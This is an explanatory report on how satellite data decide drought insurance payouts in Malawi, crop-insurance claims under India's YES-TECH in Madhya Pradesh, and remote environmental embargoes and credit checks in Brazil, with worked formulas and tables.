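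African Risk Capacity's investigators first checked the rainfall data and found that the satellite figures agreed with Malawi's rain gauges (African Risk Capacity, 2016). They then surveyed households with researchers from Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources. The model assumed that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but the investigators found that many had switched to a 90-day variety.

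The difference matters because long-cycle maize can recover from a dry spell if rain returns later, but short-cycle maize has no time to recover if the dry spell comes in the wrong weeks. Reeves reports that about 60% of the maize planted was short-cycle. When the insurer corrected the assumption, the estimate rose from 20,594 people to about 2 million and crossed the threshold. The insurer issued an amended policy and announced a payment of $8.1 million in November 2016.

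This mistake came from an outdated record of what was growing, much like an outdated property boundary in the Brazilian credit checks, so a better satellite would not have prevented it. An interim analysis by the insurer suggested that one cause was that the people who set up the model had concentrated on making it reproduce past droughts, and farmers had since changed what they planted.

Even the corrected figure of 2 million people was less than a third of the official count of 6.5 million. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap affected how much Malawi received. The policy's thresholds equate to about $42 a person. If costs rose in proportion, 2 million people would cost about $84 million, which is $26 million above the threshold, so Malawi received roughly a third of the excess. On the same terms, a figure of 6.5 million would have triggered the maximum payment of $30 million.

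Reeves blames the remaining gap partly on the model, which left out rising food prices and the effects of earlier droughts and floods. It was therefore least reliable when people were already weak from a previous bad year. VOA reported that the insurer rejected ActionAid's findings and said it had worked closely with Malawian experts to set up the model. ActionAid campaigns for other forms of aid, and the insurer was defending its product, but both agree that the wrong maize variety caused the missed payment.

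The insurer and Malawian officials disagree about how the reversal happened. The insurer told Reeves that there was no negotiation, only an agreement to change the reference crop. A senior Malawian official told him that the agency's secretariat had refused to review the decision, so the government had to take its case to the board. In The Nation's *Malawi to get K3 billion from insurer*, the finance minister said the insurer had "settled for" about $4 million, half the eventual sum. That sounds like bargaining, although he may have been describing an early estimate.

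The insurer confirmed that it had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. Germany, one of its main funders, opposed setting any precedent for negotiating payments when the agreed conditions had not been met. If a government can negotiate a payment this way, reinsurers can no longer estimate their risk from rainfall records, and the insurer had passed more than half of its $192 million drought risk to reinsurers that season. But this strictness also left Malawi without a recognised way to correct a factual error.

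The delay defeated much of the insurance's purpose. Malawi's plan expected money in May and food distribution by August, but the payment arrived in January 2017. By then the government had estimated the cost of the whole response at $395 million, about 50 times the payment.

One failure isn't enough to judge whether such policies are worth buying. A year earlier, Mauritania, Niger and Senegal together received $26 million from the same insurer for $8 million in premiums. Malawi dropped its policy for the next season but later returned, and in August 2024 it received $11.2 million after another drought, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*.

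### How Madhya Pradesh calculates a crop-insurance claim

India's national crop-insurance scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), pays far more people. It paid 6.1 million farmers for the 2025 monsoon (kharif) season, according to PIB's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* (2026), a government factsheet. Under most of its cover, officials estimate the average harvest of a crop in an insurance unit, usually a village or a group of villages under one council, and every insured grower of that crop in the unit receives the same percentage of the sum insured.

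The traditional way to estimate that average is the crop-cutting experiment. Officials choose fields at random, mark out a small plot in each, then harvest and weigh the crop. *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026), a field study for the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, gives the usual number as 8 to 24 experiments per crop in each unit, and the total across India as more than a million a year.

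101Reporters' *Fasal Bima Yojana and the art of minimising payouts* describes sample plots of 4 metres by 4 metres. Twenty-four plots of that size cover 384 square metres, less than 4% of one hectare, so a few unusual fields can distort the average for a whole village. A satellite covers every field, but it measures the light or radar signal that leaves reflect, and software has to infer the amount of grain from that.

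In 2023 India's agriculture ministry introduced the Yield Estimation System based on Technology, or YES-TECH, which estimates harvests from satellite images, weather data and field observations. Most of the participating states combine its estimate with the crop-cutting result:

yield used = w × satellite estimate + (1 − w) × crop-cutting result

Here w is the weight given to the satellite estimate. Mahaur and Khurana list five states with a weight of 30% and three with 40%, while PIB says the weight has reached 50% in some states. Madhya Pradesh moved directly to 100% for soybean, paddy and wheat, so the calculation for those crops uses no weighed harvest.

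The state's science council, MPCST, produces the estimates. It maps where each crop grows and collects satellite and weather data through the season. Field agents record the height of the crop, its foliage and the moisture of the soil at fixed points, of which there were 130,989 in August 2025. The council then uses one of two kinds of model:

- For the winter season, called rabi, a semi-physical model estimates how much sunlight the crop absorbed, how much plant matter it made from that light and how much of the plant became grain. It needs no record of past harvests.
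- For the monsoon season, a machine-learning model looks for patterns that linked images, weather and soil to recorded harvests in earlier years, and applies them to the current one.

The National Remote Sensing Centre and a committee review the results before they go to the national insurance portal. Insurers run their own models, and the committee may consider their estimates when there is a discrepancy. Insurers can therefore dispute the number that determines how much they pay. Mahaur and Khurana describe no similar opportunity for farmers.

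People do review the estimates, then, but only for whole areas. After that the formula takes over.

### The same harvest, two payments

The scheme calculates each claim like this:

claim = (threshold yield − actual yield) / threshold yield × sum insured

The actual yield is the estimated yield for the unit this season. The threshold yield is the average yield in the best five of the last seven years, multiplied by a percentage that the state sets for each crop. If the actual yield is at or above the threshold, nobody in the unit receives anything under this part of the cover.

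Mahaur and Khurana use two imaginary villages to show the effect of past records. Both harvest 750 kg of soybean per hectare in 2025 and have a sum insured of Rs 42,000 per hectare, and the state percentage is 90%.

| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded yields, 2019–2024 (kg/ha) | 1,050; 1,100; 800; 1,000; 1,150; 1,250 | 750; 850; 810; 825; 850; 900 |
| Actual yield, 2025 (kg/ha) | 750 | 750 |
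| Average of the best five years (kg/ha) | 1,110 | 847 |
| Threshold yield (kg/ha) | 999 | 762.3 |
| Shortfall | 24.9% | 1.6% |
| Claim per hectare | Rs 10,468 | Rs 678 |

If Village B's land is poorer, the small payment is fair, because 750 kg is close to what its farmers normally harvest. But if officials used to record falsely low yields so that farmers could claim, the same formula now underpays everyone in the village, including small farmers who never benefited from the false figures.

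Errors in the satellite estimate also have large effects. Insurers' remote-sensing staff told Mahaur and Khurana that the estimates could be off by 20–30%. Suppose the true harvest in Village A is 750 kg, crop-cutting measures it correctly, and the satellite estimate is 20% too high, at 900 kg. The correct claim is Rs 10,468, and how much of it the farmers lose depends on the weight given to the satellite estimate.

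| Weight of the satellite estimate | Yield used (kg/ha) | Claim per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 795 | Rs 8,577 |
| 40% | 810 | Rs 7,946 |
| 50% | 825 | Rs 7,315 |
| 100% | 900 | Rs 4,162 |

An estimate 20% too low would raise the claim at full weight to Rs 16,775. In Village B, an overestimate of less than 2% is enough to cancel the payment.

A lower satellite weight also carries a risk, because it gives crop-cutting errors more influence on the payout. If someone falsely recorded Village A's harvest as 500 kg and the satellite estimate was correct, a state using a 30% weight would pay Rs 17,826 per hectare instead of Rs 10,468. The right weight depends on which source is less accurate, and nobody has published a comparison that settles this for Madhya Pradesh.

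### What fifty farmers said

Mahaur and Khurana interviewed about 50 farmers from 13 villages in Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha districts. They also spoke to local and state officials, insurers, farmers' organisations and the science council. They chose these districts because farmers there had demanded an end to satellite-based claims. More than 537,000 farmers in the three districts are insured under the scheme, so the interviews can explain the complaints but can't show how common they are.

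Large soybean growers were the most unhappy. They said their payments had fallen since the change and no longer reflected their losses. One farmer in Sehore reported no payment in four years, despite losing more than 60% of his soybean in at least two of them.

Several farmers described plants that looked healthy and ready to harvest but had empty pods. An agricultural extension officer in Bhopal confirmed multiple cases. A satellite image can't show the inside of a pod. The field checks the study lists, such as crop height and soil moisture, wouldn't reveal empty pods either, but weighing a harvested sample would.

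State officials answered that empty pods come from poor farm management or the choice of seed. They may be right, but the formula bases payouts on yield. If the model counted those plants as productive, it overestimated the harvest, whatever the cause.

The study notes that semi-physical models work well for wheat and paddy because leaf growth closely follows final yield. Soybean in Madhya Pradesh is harder to assess. It grows under monsoon cloud, and some farmers sow it at nearly twice the recommended density, which makes the state of the crop hard to judge from above. Soybean has the largest share of the field-check points, 41%, but district officials said that staff sometimes did these checks mainly to meet targets, so a large number of points may not mean the data are good.

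Officials also described two neighbours with fields of the same size who received Rs 40,000 and Rs 60,000 for similar losses. In an area-based scheme this should not happen if both grew the same crop in the same insurance unit. The fields may have been in different units, the farmers may have insured different crops, or one may have received an extra payment for hail or flooding, which the scheme assesses farm by farm. Mahaur and Khurana do not trace the cause. The neighbours would have struggled to trace it themselves, because farmers did not know how the system calculated losses or whom to ask.

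Under the old system, farmers could talk to the patwari, the village revenue official. Now even district officers often don't know the details of an estimate and say they can't answer complaints properly. PIB reports that a national helpline opened in 2024 has resolved 99.66% of 2.6 million grievances, but that figure counts closed cases, not how many farmers got a wrong estimate corrected.

### Were the old records false?

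Other people interviewed for the study described the manual system as unfair. Small farmers said that they got little, while large landowners used friendships with patwaris and politicians to obtain generous claims. District officials said that staff often understated yields and that some farmers received money without any loss. They saw the loss of this influence as the real reason for the protests.

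Insurers also argued that years of falsely low yields had lowered the threshold, so today's losses look small, as in Village B. Mahaur and Khurana accept this as the main explanation for the lower claims.

The study doesn't test this plausible argument against independently measured harvests. Much of the support comes from insurers, who save money when claims fall, and from officials responsible for the new system. The small farmers are better witnesses because they had nothing to gain from defending the system, but their account is also incomplete. Under an area average, every insured soybean grower in the unit should receive the same payout rate, so a false average would have helped small farmers too. Favouritism would be easier in claims that officials assess farm by farm.

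The machine-learning model raises another difficulty. State officials said that it learned from the old crop-cutting records and had inherited their errors. If those records were too low, the model should tend to produce low estimates too, and low estimates increase claims. Suppose every past yield was 20% too low and the model copied the bias exactly. The threshold and the actual yield would both shrink by a fifth, and the claim would not change:

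(0.8 × threshold − 0.8 × actual) / (0.8 × threshold) = (threshold − actual) / threshold

The insurers' explanation therefore holds only to the extent that the model is free of the bias in its training data. It should apply most strongly to wheat, because the semi-physical wheat model doesn't use past yields, yet the study found wheat growers among the more satisfied. Perhaps officials falsified wheat records less, or wheat farmers had fewer losses to claim.

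Later claims will give a partial test of whether false yield records are the main reason claims fell. The threshold uses the best five of seven years, so five normal seasons of accurate, higher yields would replace the false ones. Suppose officials recorded 850 kg a year in a village that actually harvested 1,110 kg. In a bad year with a harvest of 750 kg, farmers there would receive Rs 824 per hectare under the old records, Rs 7,209 after three accurate seasons and the full Rs 10,468 after five. The satellite estimates began in 2023, so if claims for comparable losses haven't recovered by about 2028, false records are unlikely to be the main cause.

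The payment figures don't yet show whether YES-TECH has reduced payouts. Down To Earth (2026) reported in August that monsoon-season claims in the three districts fell from Rs 2.18 billion in 2018 to Rs 552 million in 2024, and winter claims from Rs 1.1 billion to Rs 93 million. But YES-TECH began only in the last two years of that period, and the weather also changed. State officials said recent seasons had been favourable, while farmers said they suffered heavy losses almost every year.

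The state as a whole is still paying large sums. In July 2026 it transferred Rs 14.6 billion to 1.05 million farmers for the 2025 monsoon season, according to Prokerala's *MP CM transfers Rs 1,460 crore crop insurance to farmers* (2026). The payments averaged about Rs 13,900 per farmer and reached roughly 39% of those PIB counts as insured that season.

### Did farmers get their money sooner?

Faster payment is the clearest benefit in the study. District officials said that claims used to take several years to be paid. Some farmers who grew wheat and paddy as well as soybean were satisfied with the new system because the money came on time. Paddy growers in Jabalpur, outside the study area, received payouts after years without any.

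Even with the improvement, payments were slow. The July 2026 payment came around nine months after the autumn harvest of the monsoon crop, and some farmers had still received nothing. Down To Earth described a farmer in Sehore who lost more than a third of his soybean in the 2025 season and had heard nothing from the insurer a year after claiming. In September 2026, more than 200 tractors joined a protest in Bhopal district, whose leaders said that insurance payments for 2024–25 had still not arrived, according to Free Press Journal's *Over 200 Tractors Hit Roads As Farmers Rally Against Satellite-Based Crop Surveys* (2026).

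Satellites can shorten only part of the wait for a payout. Insurers must pay within 21 days of receiving the yield data, but the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Farmers Benefitted Under PMFBY* (2025) also attributes delays to states paying their share of the premium late, banks submitting incorrect insurance proposals, and insurers and states disputing the yield figures. A faster estimate helps with these disputes only if both sides accept it. Since 2024 the national portal has automatically charged late insurers a 12% penalty, which may speed up payouts as much as satellites do.

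Despite the complaints, Mahaur and Khurana want YES-TECH to expand. They recommend that other states move gradually to a weight of 100%, with better field checks, training for local officials and consultation with farmers. For villages with doubtful records, they suggest temporarily replacing the threshold with an "ideal yield". Insurers raised the same idea, although it would increase their payments unless premiums rose too. Using an ideal yield would bring Village B's claim close to Village A's if both villages have similar land. But somebody would have to set that yield, and they could face the same local pressure that affected the old yield records.

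At a panel discussion in May 2026, a senior agriculture official from Maharashtra said that satellite yield estimates differed tremendously from crop-cutting results in some of the state's districts and called for independent analysis, according to Down To Earth (2026). Analysts could weigh the harvest from whole fields under supervision and compare it with the results of both methods. This would cost little compared with the claims that depend on the answer, and it should be done before other states give up crop-cutting.

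### The one-rupee claims

In November 2025 India's agriculture minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, ordered an investigation into crop insurance payments of only Re 1, Rs 3 and Rs 5. The farmers were in Maharashtra and in Sehore, a part of Madhya Pradesh in his own constituency, as Lokmat Times' *Strict orders issued to speed up farmers' crop insurance claims* (2025) reported. Madhya Pradesh relies wholly on satellites for its main crops, but that alone does not show that satellites caused these payments.

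After farmers complained about very small payouts from PMFBY, India's crop insurance scheme, officials told the agriculture minister that some farmers had filed several applications for different fields and crops, and that the small sums were part payments which they would adjust after surveys. He rejected this explanation and ordered field visits and a review of how accurate the remote-sensing assessments were (KNN India, *Agriculture Minister Orders Probe Into Nominal PMFBY Payouts After Farmer Complaints*, 2025). The review shows that he suspected the satellite estimates, but the evidence doesn't establish that they produced the small payments.

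Very small claims also occurred before YES-TECH. Krishi Jagran reports that in the 2022 monsoon season, 283 applications in Maharashtra had claims below Rs 100 and 21,603 had claims below Rs 1,000. It attributes some of these to multiple applications and very small insured areas.

Satellites remain a possible cause in Sehore. KNN India mentions farmers there who received almost nothing because the assessment put their loss at a minute percentage. The formula gives that result when the estimated yield is just below the threshold. But a payment of exactly Re 1 on a hectare in Village A would require an estimate only 24 grams below the 999 kg threshold. That would be very unlikely for any one village, so part payments or tiny plots are more likely explanations for most of the one-rupee cases. An investigator could determine the cause of each case from the crop, the season, the insured area and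 the yield the insurer used.

In May 2026 the same minister announced that satellite assessments would replace surveys by revenue staff and determine how much compensation farmers receive. *फसलों के सर्वे में अब नहीं होगी गड़बड़ी* (पटैरिया, 2026), a Hindi report on the announcement for ETV Bharat, includes no result from the review he had ordered six months earlier.

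## What happens when satellite alerts block the use or financing of land?

In Brazil, satellite evidence can stop a farmer from using land or from borrowing money to plant it. Through a remote embargo, Ibama can forbid the use of a cleared area without visiting it, but it must first conclude that the clearing was illegal. Under a separate credit rule, a bank refuses subsidised loans for any property on the environment ministry's list of recent clearing. This rule applies to the whole property, not just the cleared area, and nobody has to establish that the owner broke the law.

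### How a remote embargo works

Ibama's staff start with a polygon of cleared forest. They use Prodes, INPE's annual map, for large batches. According to Mongabay, they can use DETER for recent clearing, a faster INPE system that processes images every 15 days and sends alerts to Ibama. Staff look for a clearing permit in the federal system and some state databases, and check the CAR property register to see who has declared the land. If they find no permit, Ibama issues and publishes an embargo, which takes effect immediately.

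Brazil's Forest Code limits an embargo to the place where the illegal clearing happened, so subsistence farming and unrelated work elsewhere on the property may continue. But buyers often avoid the whole property. *Relatório Final* (Senado Federal, 2025), the report of a Senate subcommittee that investigated the embargoes that year, describes slaughterhouses that refuse cattle from any property on the official lists. Credit rules also bar most loans to a property with an embargo. If Ibama embargoed the eight cleared hectares on the invented farm from the first section, the owner could lose the buyer for cattle raised on the rest of the farm.

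Ibama intends at least part of this wider effect. According to the technical note that Franco forwarded to the Senate, publication serves to limit trade in goods from illegally cleared land and to restrict credit. Fines put much less pressure on owners. A representative of the agents' association told Mongabay that offenders usually pay less than 5% of their fines, and that many pay nothing because the cases expire after repeated appeals.

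An owner can contest the embargo after it takes effect, or ask Ibama to lift it. Lifting it can take a long time, because the state generally has to analyse the property's CAR entry first. Acre had finished analysing only 5% of its entries and Rondônia 6.3%, according to figures the states gave the subcommittee. Acre's environment department said that a correct application takes 30 to 45 days and that embargoed owners can ask for priority.

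Until 30 June 2027, owners whose CAR entries are pending can still borrow if they prove they are actively bringing the property into compliance, according to *Voto 82/2025–CMN* (Ministério da Fazenda, 2025), the finance ministry's official proposal for the current credit rules.

### What a site visit costs

Jair Schmitt, Ibama's director of environmental protection, told Mongabay that the agency issues around 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, covering about 500,000 hectares, and that about half are issued remotely. The first two rows of this table are his figures. The last two are estimates based on those figures for 2,000 remote embargoes, assuming that these have the same average size as the rest.

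| | In the field | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoes per agent per day | 2 | Up to 10 |
| Cost per hectare | About 50 reais | 3.54 reais |
| Agent-days for 2,000 embargoes | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cost for 250,000 hectares | 12.5 million reais | 885,000 reais |

On these figures, visiting every site would take an extra 800 agent-days and 11.6 million reais a year. That is about one extra day a year for each of Ibama's 750 inspectors, which seems manageable.

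The real workload is probably heavier, because agents travel in teams and the two-a-day average comes from places they chose to visit, which may be easier to reach. Visits can also be dangerous. In March 2025, about 30 people ambushed five agents in an Indigenous territory in Amazonas and set fire to a vehicle. Still, based on these figures, Ibama could probably visit more of the doubtful cases than it does now.

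The totals are also uncertain. Mongabay reports that Ibama issued 3,520 embargoes for deforestation across Brazil between January and September 2025, 60% of them in the Amazon. That is about 2,100 Amazon embargoes in nine months, or 2,800 a year at the same pace, well below Schmitt's figure of 4,000. Schmitt's figure may be a rough average, or the two counts may treat collective orders differently.

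### One notice, hundreds of properties

A September 2024 decree lets Ibama put many polygons into one order if they show the same type of offence. The agency groups them by municipality and publishes a notice in the official gazette and on its website. The technical note Franco forwarded gives the totals up to December 2025. The last column divides the embargoed area by the number of properties.

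| State | Properties embargoed | Share of registered properties | Area embargoed (ha) | Average per property (ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acre | 1,033 | 2.0% | 11,947 | 12 |
| Amazonas | 314 | 0.3% | 4,978 | 16 |
| Mato Grosso | 28 | 0.01% | 278 | 10 |
| Pará | 1,636 | 0.5% | 27,245 | 17 |
| Rondônia | 819 | 0.5% | 13,420 | 16 |

Ibama's president, Rodrigo Agostinho, wrote in a covering letter that these small shares prove the agency targets illegal clearing precisely. They do not, because an agency that embargoed 3,830 properties at random would report the same overall share.

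Schmitt's figures imply an average of about 125 hectares per embargo, while the collective notices average 15. Remote orders cost little to issue, so Ibama can use them on clearings that would hardly justify a long journey. These orders probably also reach more owners who can't afford a lawyer.

Ibama also has a reason to embargo large areas. A federal plan drawn up under Supreme Court supervision set a target of 300,000 hectares of embargoes in the Amazon and Pantanal for 2025. An agency can meet a target in hectares without checking whether each embargo is correct.

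The political reaction was strongest in Pará. Ibama embargoed 544 properties in Altamira, one of the municipalities with the most deforestation. In May 2025 a delegation of politicians and agribusiness people from the state travelled to Brasília to protest. Owners also challenged the embargoes in court, but in October 2025 the Supreme Court suspended more than 20 lower-court cases. It explained in November that Ibama could continue the embargoes if it gave each owner a hearing, which could take place after the embargo.

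That order did not settle whether the 2024 decree is constitutional. The national farm confederation, CNA, has challenged the decree in a separate Supreme Court case, which was still open when the Senate subcommittee reported in December 2025.

### Should owners get a hearing first?

Several owners of embargoed land told the subcommittee that they never received a letter and learned of the embargo when a slaughterhouse refused their cattle or a bank refused a loan. Others said that the fire or clearing had been on a neighbour's land. An owner who learns of an embargo through a refusal has already lost income and has to prove a mistake while unable to sell.

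These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The owners came forward to a subcommittee whose chairman, Jaime Bagattoli, had already proposed a bill to require prior notice.

Ibama answers that the satellite maps show thousands of new polygons a year, and that if it had to complete a separate case for each before acting, owners could remove the timber, plant pasture and start earning from the land. It also argues that an embargo is a precaution, not a penalty. Fines come later, after an individual hearing.

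The claim that an embargo is not a penalty is hard to reconcile with the rest of the technical note, which calls the economic damage a legitimate deterrent. The legal label makes little difference to a farmer who can't sell cattle. Ibama's argument about speed is better, but its strength depends on how recent the image is. A fresh DETER alert may show a clearing still under way, and a warning could prompt the owner to finish it quickly. Prodes maps clearing once a year, so the trees in its polygons may have been cut many months earlier. A few weeks' notice would then put less forest at risk, although the owner could still use the time to plant grass or sell cattle.

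Both sides rely on the same administrative procedure law, which allows notice through the official gazette when the people concerned are unknown or have no fixed address. Ibama says this is common in the Amazon, where land claims overlap and many occupants are hard to trace.

But the agency's own table counts properties in the CAR, so it had a declared holder for each of the 3,830. The declaration may be false, and the declared holder may not have cleared the forest. Ibama could still write to the holder on the day it publishes the embargo. This would not delay the order, and an honest owner would not have to hear about it from a cattle buyer.

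Marina Silva, the former environment minister, compared remote embargoes to speed cameras, whose fines are valid even though no officer stops the driver. This is a good answer to people who object to satellite evidence, but a weaker one to the complaint about notice, since a driver normally gets a letter before having to pay.

Mato Grosso's environment secretary told the subcommittee that her state checks its databases and notifies owners before it penalises them. It also holds settlement meetings at which an owner can agree in writing to repair the damage and, in some cases, leave with the embargo lifted. Her account suggests that prior notice can work, at least for a state with good records. To answer Ibama's objection, the state would also need to show how much clearing continued between the notice and the penalty.

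### How a farm gets onto the credit list

The credit rule has had three starting dates. The National Monetary Council (CMN), which sets Brazil's credit rules, adopted it in December 2024 and planned to begin in January 2026. In December 2025 it moved the date for larger properties to 1 April 2026. On 12 May 2026, six weeks after the checks began, it passed Resolution 5,303, which requires banks to start checking large properties in January 2027 and small ones in January 2028, according to RegAlert's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026). The resolution covers only loans from controlled and earmarked funds, according to the industry federation FIERGS.

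In the December 2025 text, published by Brazil's central bank, a large property is one larger than four fiscal modules, a unit of land area whose size varies by municipality.

The first section described how the environment ministry builds its list of properties with clearing after 31 July 2019. Some of the less visible choices matter a great deal to particular farmers:

- The list leaves out land-reform settlements and the territories of traditional communities, because most of their members are small family farmers.
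- A property whose CAR entry is suspended or cancelled goes on the list with any amount of clearing.
- If a property lies in two biomes, the ministry applies the more generous threshold.
- The thresholds do not protect a property that already has an embargo.

The Ministério do Meio Ambiente planned to refresh the register data every 15 days at first, and the clearing data whenever INPE updated it. An owner who corrects a boundary could therefore come off the list within weeks of the correction entering the register.

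The thresholds are the same whatever the size of the farm. In the Amazon, clearing seven hectares blocks credit to a 10,000-hectare ranch just as clearing 700 hectares would, even if the loan is for a different field planted long before 2019. An embargo is narrower in this respect, at least formally.

The council decided to start with larger farms after a University of São Paulo research group overlaid the same two maps. Of the properties that might lose credit, 85% were smaller than four fiscal modules, but they accounted for 33% of the clearing. The average large property had cleared more than 11 times as much as the average small one. Starting with the large farms covers two-thirds of the clearing and affects about one in seven of the listed farms.

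Ministério da Fazenda acknowledges that the study could not determine which clearings were legal, partly because the federal data lacked some state permits. It also skipped the usual assessment of the rule's impact, citing urgency. Five months later, the council delayed the rule by nine months.

### Permits, orchards and fallow fields

CNA published advice for farmers on the day the checks began. *Nota Técnica CNA Nº 09/2026* (Goulart, Rios and Ananias, 2026) lists the documents an owner can show the bank. The right document depends on why the property is on the list.

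| What happened on the land | What the owner can use |
|---|---|
| The owner cleared native vegetation with a permit | The clearing permit |
| The owner cleared without a permit and has agreed to repair the damage | A signed conduct agreement |
| The analyst mistook an orchard, plantation or fallow field for native vegetation | A technical report, and a challenge to the polygon at INPE |
| The clearing belongs to a neighbour | A technical report showing the overlap, and a corrected boundary in the register |

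The conduct agreement in the second row may let an owner who broke the law borrow while repairing the damage. Resolution 5,303, passed six weeks after CNA's note, also defines environmental commitments for owners bringing their land into compliance, according to RegAlert.

Goulart and colleagues report that farmers had lost credit or insurance after removing an old orchard, preparing fallow land for planting, or replacing eucalyptus with coffee. They do not name or count the farms. Their note appeared on the first day of the compulsory checks but describes refusals in earlier months, so some banks and insurers must have been using the data voluntarily. The postponement may not help farmers who deal with those firms.

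An orchard or eucalyptus plantation should never appear in the Prodes record, because Prodes tracks native vegetation and masks out land that was already cleared. If one does appear, an analyst must have classified the trees as native at some point. Such errors may be more likely outside the Amazon, where the maps are newer and users have had less time to find old mistakes. INPE has mapped the Amazon since the 1980s, but the Cerrado record dates from 2018 and the other biomes followed in 2022, according to an article in Broadcast (2026). Fallow land is harder to judge, since native plants may return after a few years and look much like vegetation that was never cleared.

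Opponents of the rule often cite a much larger number: 5.4 million Prodes records on rural properties up to October 2025, counted by DATAGRO, an agricultural consultancy. This can't be the number of farms wrongly refused credit. The whole Prodes record held about 6.5 million polygons by 2024, so the count probably includes decades of clearing, much of it real and older than the rule's 2019 cut-off.

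CNA argues that, even if the maps were accurate, the Forest Code allows a bank to refuse credit only when there is an embargo, and that the rule makes lawful farmers prove their innocence. It also says that the state has analysed only 7.2% of CAR entries, so it is enforcing its rules against farmers before finishing its own share of the work. CNA has backed a bill to limit environmental conditions on credit and a legislative decree to cancel the check.

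Farm businesses do not all agree about Prodes. An article in Broadcast, which the soy industry association Abiove posted on its website, defends it as perhaps the best system of its kind in the world. The article argues that buyers and lenders have to check for illegal clearing because a transaction links them to it. Soy traders sell to foreign customers who ask about deforestation, so they have more to lose from a weak check than a farmer does.

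### What 94.5% accuracy leaves open

Agostinho's letter says that Prodes has a proven overall accuracy of 94.5%, and that this, together with register checks and expert analysis, ensures geographical and legal precision. The figure comes from a study that covered only the state of Mato Grosso in 2014. It measures how often the map agreed with a reference about whether land had been cleared. No satellite accuracy figure can measure legal precision, because satellite images don't show whether there was a permit.

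Two probabilities determine how often a flag marks an illegal clearing:

P(illegal, given a flag) = P(cleared, given a flag) × P(illegal, given that it was cleared)

In the Amazon, 98.5% of flags mark real clearing and about 90% of that clearing is unlawful, according to the figures in the first section. Together, these mean that about 89% of flags mark unlawful clearing. If nobody looked for permits, roughly one flag in nine would be a mapping error or a lawful clearing.

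Ibama does look for permits. The table shows what would happen if its search found 80% of those that exist. That share and the two lower rates of illegality are invented.

| Share of clearing that is illegal | Flags that are illegal clearings, with no permit check | Flags left after a permit check that are illegal clearings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 96% |
| 50% | 49% | 81% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% |

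The top row describes an embargo in the Amazon reasonably well. If 96% of remote embargoes were correct, 2,000 a year would include about 75 on land where nobody had cleared illegally. An agency might accept that rate if it corrected the mistakes quickly, but quick correction is unlikely because the analysis of CAR entries is slow.

The credit list belongs in the middle column, because the ministry does not check for permits itself and warns in its disclaimer that an overlap does not imply an offence. The list also covers the whole country. In a region where half the clearing has a permit, about half the listed properties would belong to owners who had done nothing wrong, even with an almost perfect map. These owners could still borrow, but only after finding the permit and persuading the bank to accept it.

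So the same satellite data are much better evidence for an embargo in the Amazon than for refusing credit nationwide. The ministry could make its list stronger evidence for refusing credit by checking it against federal and state permits before publishing it, as Ibama does before imposing an embargo.

### Did embargoes slow deforestation?

Amazon deforestation has halved since the start of 2023, and supporters credit remote embargoes with much of the fall, according to Mongabay. Márcio Astrini of the Climate Observatory, a network of environmental groups, told the outlet that the embargoes had contributed to record declines.

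Embargoes could plausibly deter clearing, because an owner who clears forest to raise cattle expects to sell them, and an embargo can cut off both buyers and bank credit within days. The area affected is also large enough to matter. Ibama embargoes 500,000 hectares (5,000 square kilometres) a year, while the whole Amazon lost 9,001 square kilometres of forest in the year to July 2023. The Broadcast article, however, says embargoed areas are a small fraction of illegal clearing. That comparison may include older clearing and other biomes.

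The timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. Ibama has issued remote embargoes since 2016, yet its technical note describes high deforestation from 2018 to 2022, so having the tool was evidently not enough. The government used it more after 2023, but it was also pursuing other enforcement, including raids in which agents destroy machinery. A simple comparison of the years before and after can't separate these effects.

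Comparing embargoed municipalities with others is also misleading, because Ibama mainly chose places with heavy recent clearing. Suppose a municipality usually loses 60 square kilometres of forest a year but loses 90 in one exceptional year. Ibama then embargoes land there, and the next year the loss returns to 60. That one-third drop would have happened even without the embargoes.

The selection rules allow a fairer test. One criterion for the government's priority list is a loss of at least 80 square kilometres in the latest year. A municipality that lost 82 is probably much like one that lost 78, but only the first meets that criterion. If clearing later fell much further in municipalities just above the line than in those just below it, enforcement would be a likely cause. Researchers would also have to check nearby areas, since people may move their clearing elsewhere. Once the credit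 rule returns, they should also look for an increase in clearings just below 6.25 hectares.

### The bill against satellite-only embargoes

On 20 May 2026 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed bill 2564/2025, which would ban embargoes that rest only on satellite detection. The bill is not law. Mongabay reported that Congress had passed it, but noted in the same article that it still had to go to the Senate.

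The bill reached the Senate in June. On 10 August the Senate sent it to the justice committee, with the environment committee to follow, and on 18 August the justice committee asked Senator Jaques Wagner to write a report. That is the latest step listed in the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2026).

News reports disagree about what the bill would require. Mongabay says that inspectors would have to confirm a clearing on the ground before taking immediate action. The clause quoted in Correio Braziliense's *PL restringe as fiscalizações ambientais; entenda* (2026) is less demanding. It requires that the owner receive notice and a "reasonable period" to send explanations and documents when the detection is remote. Under that wording, Ibama could still embargo land remotely after hearing the owner. The clause's effect would depend largely on whether a "reasonable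 period" meant ten days or six months.

The bill would also affect enforcement that doesn't rely on satellites. According to O Liberal's *Câmara aprova projeto de lei que proíbe embargo ambiental*, it would require notice before precautionary measures in general, and a whole case could be annulled if an agency used such a measure as an early punishment. These measures include seizing machinery, and giving an illegal miner notice before seizing an excavator would defeat the purpose of the seizure. The bill's breadth may explain why Schmitt said that it could jeopardise around 70% of Ibama's actions in the Amazon, although only about half of the agency's embargoes there are remote.

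The bill's rapporteur, Marussa Boldrin, said that farmers wake up to find their properties embargoed with no inspection and no chance to defend themselves. The environment ministry opposed the bill because it would weaken enforcement. The Chamber approved it by a symbolic vote, which leaves no record of how each deputy voted.

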